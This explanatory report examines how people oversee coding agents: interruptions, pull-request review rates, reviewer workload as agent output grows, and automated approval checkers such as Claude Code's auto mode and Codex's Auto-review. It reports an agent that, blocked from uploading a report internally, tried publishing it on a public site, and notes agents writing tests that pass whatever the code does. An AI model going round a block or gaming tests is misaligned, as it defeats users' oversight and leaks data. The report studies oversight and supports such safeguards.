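People also seem to interrupt agents more often to correct them than to stop dangerous actions. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the common reasons was to stop a dangerous action. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching an agent may help keep it on the right task but do little to prevent destructive actions.

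Timing is part of the problem, because a command that deletes a folder may finish before the user has read it. Many users don't step in until the agent has stopped. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. When the researchers also counted corrections made after a turn ended, the share rose to about half of all user prompts.

Monitoring is supposed to replace permission prompts, but people's attention to it may decline in the same way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect an agent when necessary, but 40% said they sometimes let it run with little monitoring, and 42% said they sometimes skim or skip its displayed reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee found individual permission messages easy to understand but, after bypassing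 them, no longer knew what the agent was doing.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom compensate by examining permission requests more closely or using more safeguards. They propose that future research test whether people who watch agents work and interrupt them are less careful in reviewing permission requests.

That would show whether monitoring replaces approval, but not whether it is as effective. To test its effectiveness, researchers could follow the same users before and after they turn on auto-approval, and count refusals and interruptions together. They could also display a fake dangerous command during an auto-approved session, as Anthropic did in its permission prompts, and record whether the user presses stop before a real command would have finished.

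## Do people review agents' pull requests, and what does it cost them?

A developer who lets an agent run without permission prompts can still check its work afterwards in the pull request. Public projects on GitHub keep a record of each pull request, so researchers can see what reviewers did as well as ask them about it. All of this evidence comes from coding, mostly in open-source projects.

### How many requests have no review?

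Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in fairly popular GitHub repositories. They used AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, mostly from 2025. They found no recorded review by a person or a program for 61.4% of the requests. Agents alone reviewed another 22.7%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

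People's pull requests often go without review too. Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people, all from repositories where the dataset had requests from both.

| | Agents' requests | People's requests |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Some recorded human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Of reviewed requests, reviewed only by people | 8.1% | 25.2% |
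| Of reviewed requests, reviewed by people and agents | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Of reviewed requests, reviewed only by agents | 57.6% | 52.9% |

In these repositories, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to get a review than people's. The 61.4% comes mainly from the other repositories, where about 74% of agents' pull requests got no review. Some of those repositories probably belong to developers who work alone with an agent and have no colleague to ask for a review.

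Agents' and people's pull requests differ more clearly in who reviews them. Among requests that were reviewed, people did the reviewing without help from agents on 25.2% of people's requests but only 8.1% of agents' requests. On agents' requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on people's requests. A reviewer might write such an instruction after finding a fault in the code, or after only glancing at an error message.

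Duma and colleagues counted most other human comments as review, including "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"). Even with those included, people's pull requests averaged 0.74 human review comments and agents' pull requests averaged 0.43. The study didn't control for the size or difficulty of the changes, so the agents' pull requests may have given reviewers less to comment on.

The record also can't show whether a maintainer read a pull request if they left no comment. The study counts a request merged without comment as unreviewed, even if the maintainer read every line.

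### Why does another study find so little outside review?

In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) also started from AIDev, but their results look very different. They counted pull requests that received no comment or review from anyone except AI bots and the account that opened the request.

| Who opened the request | Merged requests with no outside comment or review |
|---|---|
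| A person working with an agent | 79.0% |
| A person without an agent | 19.8% |
| An agent's own account | 1.7% |

The gap between 79.0% and 1.7% probably has a lot to do with whose account counts as the author. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the date format on invoices, and the agent opens the pull request from its own account. When she comments that the day should come before the month, she counts as an outside reviewer. If her tool had opened the request from her account, she would be the author, and the same comment wouldn't count.

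This also explains part of the difference from the results of Duma and colleagues, who counted reviews by AI agents and didn't separate agents' requests by account. They also used a small set of human requests that the dataset's creators had chosen to resemble the agents' requests, while Gao and colleagues collected 174,567 human requests from the same repositories and period as the agents' requests.

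The account problem doesn't explain the gap between 79.0% and 19.8%, because a person opened the request in both cases. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use agents mostly for easy changes, but they didn't test this.

Most merged pull requests that people made with agents came from contributors who had written none of the project's existing code. Of these requests, 87% had no outside feedback, and they merged in about four hours on average. Requests from contributors who also had no code in the project but worked without an agent took 3.7 days to merge and received far more reviews.

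Maintainers seem unlikely to accept strangers' code within four hours with little scrutiny. A stranger can't normally merge code into someone else's project, so either a maintainer accepted these requests without comment or many of the people who submitted them were team members. The study couldn't tell when several usernames belonged to one person, so it may have classed some established developers as newcomers. Only about 1,800 people submitted the agent-assisted requests, and a few prolific developers who merge their own work could account for much of the result.

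### Do reviewers trust agents' code less?

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom said they had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents answered matching questions about code written by people and code written mainly by AI.

| What respondents said | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
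| My initial trust in its correctness is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| I usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| I usually approve once I can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If I can't verify one part in time, I block approval | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If I can't verify one part in time, I approve and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
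| Unclear ownership makes me stop and ask for more information | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests when AI had written the code (65% compared with 52%), but less likely to accept tests as sufficient reason to approve it. Their caution makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests. An agent that gets the invoice date format wrong can write a test that expects the wrong date, and the test will pass, so the reviewer has to work out independently what the invoice should show.

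Checking AI-written code can take a lot of work. To check difficult logic, 21% of respondents said they rewrite at least part of AI-written code, compared with 11% for human-written code. They reported using about three kinds of check on average in both cases. When they ranked review activities by time spent, running the code ranked higher for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones, and writing feedback ranked lower. Less feedback may be fine if nobody will learn from it, but a junior developer who submitted the pull request would miss an explanation.

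These answers are hard to reconcile with the GitHub data, which show that people took part in agents' pull requests no more often than in human ones. One reason may be that the survey recruited some of its participants from developers who had posted review comments, so it probably under-represents people who merge without commenting.

The survey may also exaggerate the difference. Respondents always answered about human-written code first, which may have encouraged them to give a different answer for AI. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did, and developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

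### Do merged requests need more fixing later?

If reviewers miss faults in agents' code, some of those faults should lead to later bug fixes. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied merged pull requests by five coding agents and by people in the same popular repositories. For each one, they looked for a bug fix that changed at least one of the same files and merged within the next 30 days.

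Two fixes to the same file may be unrelated, so the researchers also checked whether the later pull request repaired something the earlier one had introduced. Two researchers labelled 50 pairs by hand, and a language model judged the rest. In a later check, 90% of the fixes the model had identified were genuine.

Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merged requests (74 of 2,012) needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's (95 of 4,063). Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

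The overall difference is small, about 13 fixes per 1,000 merged requests, but it includes only faults that someone found and repaired within a month. If the invoice program adds tax incorrectly and nobody notices until the end of the year, the request that caused the error counts as needing no fix.

The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agents wrote worse code. A developer may merge an agent's rough version and have the agent correct it the next day, but correct her own code before merging. When an agent's work was fixed, the same agent opened the fix 70% of the time, and a person did 27% of the time. The record doesn't show who noticed the fault, so a person may have found and explained the problem even when an agent wrote the fix.

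The study can't show whether more review would have prevented some of these faults. Across all repositories, the agents' pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than those that didn't, but they had received more when compared with requests in the same repository that changed a similar number of files. Requests with ten times as many review comments and other review entries had 2.4 times the odds of needing a later fix, and those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds.

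Difficult changes probably attract more discussion and also break more often. A reviewer can still use the number of commits as a warning. A change that took an agent 20 attempts deserves a closer look than one that took two.

### What does a badly prepared request cost?

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same survey's results on workload. It describes the same recruitment and 239 responses, so the two papers can't independently confirm each other.

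Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work a pull request leaves for the reviewer when it looks finished but lacks a rationale, adequate testing or a person who will maintain it.

Suppose a maintainer of the invoice program gets a pull request called "Improve invoice handling" that changes 14 files. She can see what changed, but she has to find out which problem the change is meant to solve, decide whether all 14 files belong in the request, think of tests, and find someone who will repair the code if it breaks. The person who submitted it might be able to explain its purpose in one sentence, but if he only passed on an agent's output, he may not know it either.

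Since AI-written pull requests became common, 78% of respondents had more requests to review, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI requests from newcomers were a major problem for 26% and a minor one for another 35%. One respondent objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

Of the respondents, 65% said a vague, generic description would make them more likely to defer or skip an AI-written pull request. About half said the same of a very large, undivided request, or one that changed the program's behaviour without including tests. Deferring or skipping these requests saves reviewers time, but a useful fix may sit unread because its description was poor.

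When reviewers do respond, the discussion tends to be slightly longer than for human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), cited by Rahman and colleagues, analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of discussion when people reviewed AI-written code. Human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so the increase is about one extra round in every five conversations.

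Rounds are a poor measure of effort, though. In two-thirds of the conversations about AI-written code, an agent continued the discussion after the first human review. The reviewer has little more to do if the agent corrects one line within a minute, but has to start again if it rewrites the whole change. The average also leaves out pull requests that nobody discussed, which may have taken no time or an hour of reading.

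Reviewers also spend time on pull requests they reject. In Gao and colleagues' data, maintainers merged 55% of the requests from agents' own accounts and 83% of those that people wrote without agents. If every review took 30 minutes, reviewers would spend 54 minutes for each agent request merged and 36 minutes for each human one. The real difference may be smaller, because rejected agent requests received far fewer reviews than merged ones.

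### How do open-source projects protect maintainers' time?

Many public projects have written rules for AI contributions because anyone can send them a pull request, and agents make it easy to send dozens.

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found policies on AI-assisted contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% permitted such contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose them, and 74% required human involvement.

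A later study by Hora and colleagues, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), found that 83.3% of 281 policies permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. About two-thirds require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code or answering questions about it, and 43% hold someone accountable for the contribution. The two studies cover different sets of policies, so the rise from 78% to 83.3% doesn't show that projects are becoming more welcoming of AI.

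| Project | Its rule on AI contributions |
|---|---|
| Spec Kit, a GitHub toolkit for planning software | Contributors must disclose any AI assistance |
| Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs | It encourages disclosure, with a note in the commit message |
| Mastodon, a social network | The human contributor alone is responsible for the contribution |
| Cypress, a tool for testing websites | It neither restricts AI use nor requires disclosure |
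| Plate, a toolkit for building text editors | It welcomes AI-written and "vibe-coded" requests, made by prompting an AI with little attention to the code |

Hora and Robbes count Electron among the projects that require disclosure, although its policy says "encourage", so the true share may be slightly below 51%.

When a contributor discloses that he used an agent, the reviewer may know what kinds of mistake to look for, but she still has to read the same diff. Making him responsible for the code gives her someone to question, which helps only if he understands it. Both rules also depend on his honesty, because he can submit an agent's work as his own.

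Other rules work even if contributors lie. A project can require them to discuss the problem before sending code, limit how many pull requests they may have open, or close pull requests that lack tests. Contributors then have to do some work before the maintainer does, which makes it less attractive to send a pull request on the off chance that someone accepts it.

Rahman and colleagues report that aggressively closing pull requests was the most common countermeasure in the larger set of policies. Their own respondents sounded more patient. When a newcomer's pull request looked like quick AI output, 56% said they would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change before reviewing it. Only 13% said they would close a pull request that seemed to be unmodified AI output. Respondents may have given the answer that sounded fairer, or they may work on projects where reviewers still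 have time to ask.

These defences can also keep out useful newcomers. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 repositories and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been, according to Rahman and colleagues. This may be because maintainers received more bad pull requests, or because they became less willing to consider good ones from people they didn't know.

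It is also unclear whether written policies save maintainers time. In another study that Rahman and colleagues summarise, Chen and colleagues found more disclosure and richer review discussions in projects that had adopted AI policies. Richer discussions may improve the code, but writing them takes time.

### When is an agent's request cheap to review?

Agents' pull requests can take little effort to review. In the survey, reviewers rated how likely they were to accept different changes without further explanation, assuming the automated tests passed. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

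| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Additional tests | 79% | 62% |
| Reorganising code without changing its behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Improving performance | 23% | 12% |
| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The type of change mattered more than whether a person or an AI wrote it. Most respondents would accept AI-written cleanup, but hardly anyone would accept security-sensitive code without an explanation, even if a person wrote it. Rahman and colleagues regard the gaps between human and AI authors as upper bounds, partly because the questions about AI always came second.

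The largest gap is for reorganised code, perhaps because it is so hard to confirm that the code still behaves as before. A reviewer can see a corrected spelling in the diff, but to check reorganised code she may have to examine every part of the program that uses it. A small diff can take just as much work to review, since one altered line in a login check could let strangers read every invoice.

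A request to fix the invoice date would be cheap to review if it:

- quoted the customer's complaint;
- changed only the function that prints the date;
- included a test that failed before the change and passed after it;
- showed the same invoice before and after;
- named a developer who had checked the result and would maintain the code.

The reviewer could compare the two invoices with the complaint before reading any code, then check that the diff contained nothing else. Other changes need different evidence. For database changes, one respondent wanted to know how large the tables were and how to reverse the change if it failed.

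An agent can prepare much of this while it works, but it can also write a polished description for a bad change, or a test that would pass whatever the code did. When judging AI-written requests from newcomers, 82% of respondents gave a lot of weight to a professional response to feedback, 81% to testing evidence beyond "it works for me", and only 23% to an active GitHub profile. A good response to feedback used to be reasonable evidence that the contributor understood the code, but agents can now write those responses too.

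About a quarter of the respondents who gave usable comments on how AI had changed review communication said AI made little difference, or helped, when a trusted person took responsibility for the work. This supports the case for well-prepared requests, but only as opinion, because the survey didn't time reviews.

Researchers could measure how much time the supporting evidence saves by giving reviewers the same change with and without it, then recording how many minutes they spent and how many planted faults they missed.

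## What happens to review when agents produce more than people can read?

A well-prepared pull request takes less time to check, but a team can still get more of them than it can check. GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, a figure cited by Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*

Suppose the team that maintains the invoice program has 30 hours a week for review and needs 30 minutes per change. Its review capacity, the number of changes it can examine properly in that time, is 60 a week. Then everyone starts using coding agents, and output rises from 60 changes a week to 240. The team can:

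- let 180 changes a week pile up, so that after four weeks 720 are waiting, which is 12 weeks of review;
- spend 7.5 minutes on each change;
- review a quarter of the changes and merge the rest unread.

To compare these options with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of changes contain a serious fault, that a 30-minute review finds 60% of the faults, and that a 7.5-minute review finds 20%.

| What the team does | Faulty changes that week | Found | Merged unnoticed | Still in the queue |
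|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews everything, before agents | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Lets the queue grow | 12 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 9 |
| Spends 7.5 minutes on each | 12 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Reviews a random quarter | 12 | 1.8 | 10.2 | 0 |
| Reviews a quarter that contains half the faults | 12 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 0 |

If the team clears the queue by reading less, reviewers find at least as many faults as they did before, but miss seven to nine times as many.

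When a team can read only a quarter of its agents' pull requests, software can help choose which ones. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a model that ranks agents' pull requests by features such as their size and the types of file they change. Reading only the top 20% would cover 69% of the requests that need the most review effort. But a change can be dangerous without needing much effort to review. One altered line in a login check, for example, may attract no discussion. Demanding requests also take longer to read, and if they take an hour each, the team's 30 hours cover only an eighth of the output.

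### Can the team escape the constraint?

Hiring can widen the gap. Suppose each developer on a team produces 48 changes a week with agents and spends six hours reviewing 12. A new hire who works the same way adds 36 more changes a week than she reviews. She would need 24 hours a week to review as many changes as she produces.

Smaller changes are easier to understand, but there are more of them. If the team splits every change in half and each half takes 15 minutes to review, reviewing them all still takes 120 hours. Automated checks can help by shortening each review. If they cut the review of a full-sized change to 15 minutes, the team could review half of the 240, but that share would fall back to a quarter if the agents doubled their output again.

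The team could also accept fewer changes. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents about the future of pull requests and found that the response projects most often reported adopting was to restrict who may submit them. The web browser project Ladybird, for example, accepts code only from its maintainers. A company can't easily do the same when its own managers have asked for more output.

### A company that set out to double its output

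In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

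| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more reviewing overall, even though the share of pull requests they commented on fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end. People commented on roughly 39 of the 100 and 65 of the 310. The number with no human review rose much faster, from about 11 to 99.

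The company ended up doing some of everything listed earlier. Reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes, and more changes skipped human review. The queue also grew for a while. Among merged requests with a commented review, the slowest tenth originally took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times fell mainly because fewer requests had a commented review.

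### What the company study can establish

The study's design is strongest for measuring output. The researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after the developer began using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Because developers started at different times, this helps separate the effect of AI from events that affected the whole company, such as the new target. The method assumes that developers who adopted AI would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues.

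By this comparison, a developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and was about 46% higher at the level of use reached in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of the average increase ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the lower ones weren't clearly distinguishable from zero.

The review figures have no such comparison group. They cover one company over time, so they can't show that AI adoption caused the fall in human review. Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall resulted from that decision rather than from overloaded reviewers. A pull request labelled as AI-written was about as likely to get a human review as the same author's other pull requests that month, so people weren't singling out AI-written code for less attention.

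Reviewers at another large software company describe similar pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Of those who answered the relevant questions, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 22% said it had become easier. And 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. These answers are self-reported, and only 9% of the developers invited took part, so those who were struggling may be overrepresented.

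### Did the loss of human review do any harm?

At the company that doubled its output, the available measures of quality did not get worse. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change broke something. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end than at the start, and developers who adopted AI didn't have a larger share of them.

He and colleagues also looked for later repairs. In the week after an AI-written request merged, its author was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after one of her other requests. She was also about 5 points more likely to open a request that added a new feature. She was busier in general, and there was no sign that she spent a larger share of her time on repairs. The result was similar over two weeks.

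This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. If reviewers had been catching many obvious faults, reverts should have risen sharply when the share of requests they commented on halved.

The share of silent approvals hardly changed, while reviews with comments declined. This seems odd if the lost review was redundant. Redundancy is still possible, because reviewers may have stopped commenting on low-risk changes, and many of their earlier comments may have been about style.

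Automated review may have compensated instead, since it spread as human review declined. But the study didn't compare similar changes with and without an automated review, and its results would look the same if neither kind of review had been catching much. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents who answered said AI had improved the quality of their reviews. Yet 54% said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and people who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up.

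The measures may also have missed the harm. Two weeks is too short for slow faults to surface, and rare disasters would hardly affect the revert rate. If one change in 20,000 exposed customer data, the whole dataset would contain about ten such changes. A revert also depends on someone noticing the problem, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code.

In the study, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix requests per developer had grown to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all requests, which suggests more repair work. The data don't show whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones, but in open-source projects, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' requests were followed by slightly more fixes.

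I think the evidence rules out a large, immediate drop in quality but doesn't show which of these readings is right. A company could learn more by giving a random sample of its low-risk changes a full human review, merging similar changes without one, and comparing the faults found in each group over the following year.

### Review rates in open-source AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measured human review in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. A pull request counted as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

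The table shows merged requests in June 2026.

| Type of request | Reviewed, counting every request equally | Reviewed, weighting projects by their core contributors | Human comments per 1,000 changed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 79% | 78% | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | 71% | 78% | 1.4 |
| From very high-volume accounts | 20% | 44% | 0.8 |

In the first column, requests with detected AI use have a lower review rate, as they did in most months. The gap disappears in the second column. Suppose two projects each merge 100 AI-written requests. One has ten core contributors and reviews 80 of the requests, while the other has one and reviews 20. Counting every request equally gives a review rate of 50%, but weighting each project by its number of core contributors gives about 75%. So the gap seems to come from projects that merge many requests per core contributor. In the projects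 where most core contributors work, AI-written requests are reviewed about as often as others.

The 42 high-volume accounts each merged at least 300 requests in one of the quarters studied, or about five per working day. Their share of merged requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026, while their review rate fell from about 50% to 20%. In projects that were active in every quarter, their review rate was still 44% in June, so much of the fall comes from newer or less regularly active projects.

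Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts, which they call "fleet operators", by volume alone. The name suggests people running many agents, but they didn't establish whether agents wrote the requests, and some of the accounts were already active in early 2024. The low review rate shows that people review little of what very prolific accounts submit, whether or not agents wrote it.

Human reviewers also left fewer comments per changed line. In early 2024, they left about 4 comments per 1,000 changed lines on ordinary requests. By June 2026, the rate was 54% below that baseline for requests with no detected AI use and 64% below it for requests with detected AI use.

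Most of that fall comes from larger requests. The published monthly figures imply that the average reviewed request with no detected AI use grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600, while comments per request fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. Requests with detected AI use also got about 1.1 comments each, but were larger still, at about 770 lines. Some of the extra lines may be in automatically generated files, which the researchers didn't exclude and reviewers often have little reason to discuss.

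Also, many AI tools leave no trace in a pull request, so some requests in the first row probably contain AI-written code.

Some review may also have moved to places these studies don't cover. Treude and Baltes describe Delta, a tool from the software company Zed in which developers discuss and review changes inside their conversations with an agent. Zed turned off pull requests for Delta's own code, and by mid-September 2026, 33 people had committed 570 changes there. A dataset of pull requests would include none of them. If developers elsewhere review a change with an agent and then open an ordinary pull request, a careful review could appear in the data as a silent approval or no review at all.

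### Approving, examining and understanding

A reviewer may approve a change without examining it, or examine it without understanding the system it belongs to. Approving, examining and understanding take different amounts of time, so reviewers stop being able to keep up with each at a different volume of changes.

Suppose the invoice team needs 10 seconds to approve a change and 30 minutes to examine it. Suppose a developer also needs 10 minutes to learn how a colleague's change affects the whole program.

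| | With 60 changes a week | With 240 changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| The team approves every change | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| The team examines every change | 30 hours | 120 hours |
| One developer keeps up with all the changes | 10 hours | 40 hours |

People can keep approving changes at almost any volume, so a rule that every change needs a person's approval can stay in force long after people have stopped reading the changes. They can't keep examining every change for as long, but a team can divide that work among its members. Understanding is harder to divide, because somebody has to know how the pieces fit together.

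For example, one change makes the invoice program round the tax to the nearest penny on each line instead of on the total. Another lists every item in a bulk order on its own line. Two reviewers properly examine one change each and find nothing wrong, but nobody knows about both changes. A customer then orders 1,000 items at 12p each, with tax at 20%. The tax should be £24, but each line's 2.4p is rounded to 2p, so the invoice includes only £20 in tax.

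The company's figures fit this order of failure. As the number of requests tripled, silent approvals kept pace, while the share with a written comment roughly halved. However, a reviewer may examine a change without commenting on it, and the study didn't measure understanding.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 43% of respondents agreed that code review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the code and 38% disagreed, a difference that could easily be chance. But reviewers may find it harder to learn the reason for a change from its author, since 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change and 26% said this happened less often.

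Some interviewees worried about losing this knowledge. One called code review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product" and was therefore reluctant to hand it to an agent. Another said changes came so fast that it was hard to know which ones depended on each other.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which developers explain their work to an auditor without AI help. In their invented example, people had reviewed every pull request in a program that ranks test runs, and the team lead could explain its overall design. But he thought the program excluded runs that stopped early, when it filled in their missing scores and ranked them with the rest. The auditors had picked the program because the team was merging three times as much as before, with fewer review comments per line. Those changes were a warning sign, but the auditors couldn't tell from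 them what he had misunderstood.

A loss of understanding may go unnoticed for months, because people can rely on what they learned before they started using agents. They notice it when something breaks and nobody knows where to look. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days like that: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### Is there evidence outside coding?

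A limited search found no study of how review changes when agents multiply the number of emails, contracts or other documents people must approve. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where software drafts a clinical note from a recording of the visit and the clinician corrects it.

Checking these drafts is worthwhile. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that omissions may be especially hard to spot and that few studies measure how much work editing takes. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes on each draft.

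*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians do change the drafts, though how often varies by specialty and by section of the note. A related analysis of 200 notes, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, found that clinicians often shortened, moved or removed details of patients' social circumstances. It also warns that longer notes are harder to review efficiently and make important information harder to find.

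These studies offer little evidence about rising volume, because the number of patients limits the number of drafts. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day gets 20 notes, which would take her 90 minutes at the simulated rate. The contract assistant has no such limit, because it can draft another letter whenever it finds a clause to query.

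## How much of the approving can automated checks take over?

If people can't read everything agents produce, software can make some of the decisions for them. Auto-approval lets actions proceed without asking the user, because a standing rule, a setting or an automated check allows them. A standing rule only matches the wording or type of an action, but an automated check can compare the action with what the user asked for. The most detailed public account of such a check is about Claude Code's auto mode, and nearly all the evidence comes from coding.

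### How auto mode works

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then allows the agent to read files and edit those in the project. These two steps cover most actions. A second AI model, the classifier, decides whether to allow most of the rest, such as shell commands and network requests. Auto mode also suspends very broad rules, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

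The classifier's input contains the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's actions. It excludes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't get an action approved by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also excludes tool results, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that this has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

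A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same input and makes the final decision.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as mass deletion, changes to live systems and sending confidential data outside the project. The user can lift many of these blocks, but only by giving specific permission. "You can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite a branch's shared history, because it doesn't name the branch. She can also add a block with a message such as "don't push", but the classifier loses that instruction if Claude Code drops the message while shortening a long session. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

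When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent a reason and tells it to look for a safer way instead of a workaround. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

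### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a preview for its Team plan. An administrator had to approve it before use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using it in isolated environments.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). By November, Anthropic had made it the default on every plan in current versions of Claude Code for the terminal and the code editor VS Code. Users who have chosen another mode keep it, and organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following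 week, also on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

In March, Anthropic had recommended auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip all checks. It called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. A default applies to both groups, including careful users who never opened the settings.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a separate reviewer agent judges its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three, so it interrupted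 people three times instead of 720.

The table compares the two designs, using OpenAI's *Auto-review* for the details of Codex.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| Does the checker get the agent's explanations? | No | Yes, those that the user can also read |
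| Does it get the results from tools? | No | Yes |
| When it gives up | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it asks the user | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, it stops the agent's turn |

Codex's reviewer can confirm that a job number came from a real search, but it can also be exposed to text planted in the search results. When Anthropic gave its own classifier the explanations and results, it did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. That was one company's test of one model, so it doesn't settle which design is better.

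Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's users had approved themselves, which shows that it rarely blocks requests that users would approve. The figure is weaker evidence of good judgement, because some of those users may have approved without reading, and a checker that did the same would also score well.

### False blocks and missed cases

In March, Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

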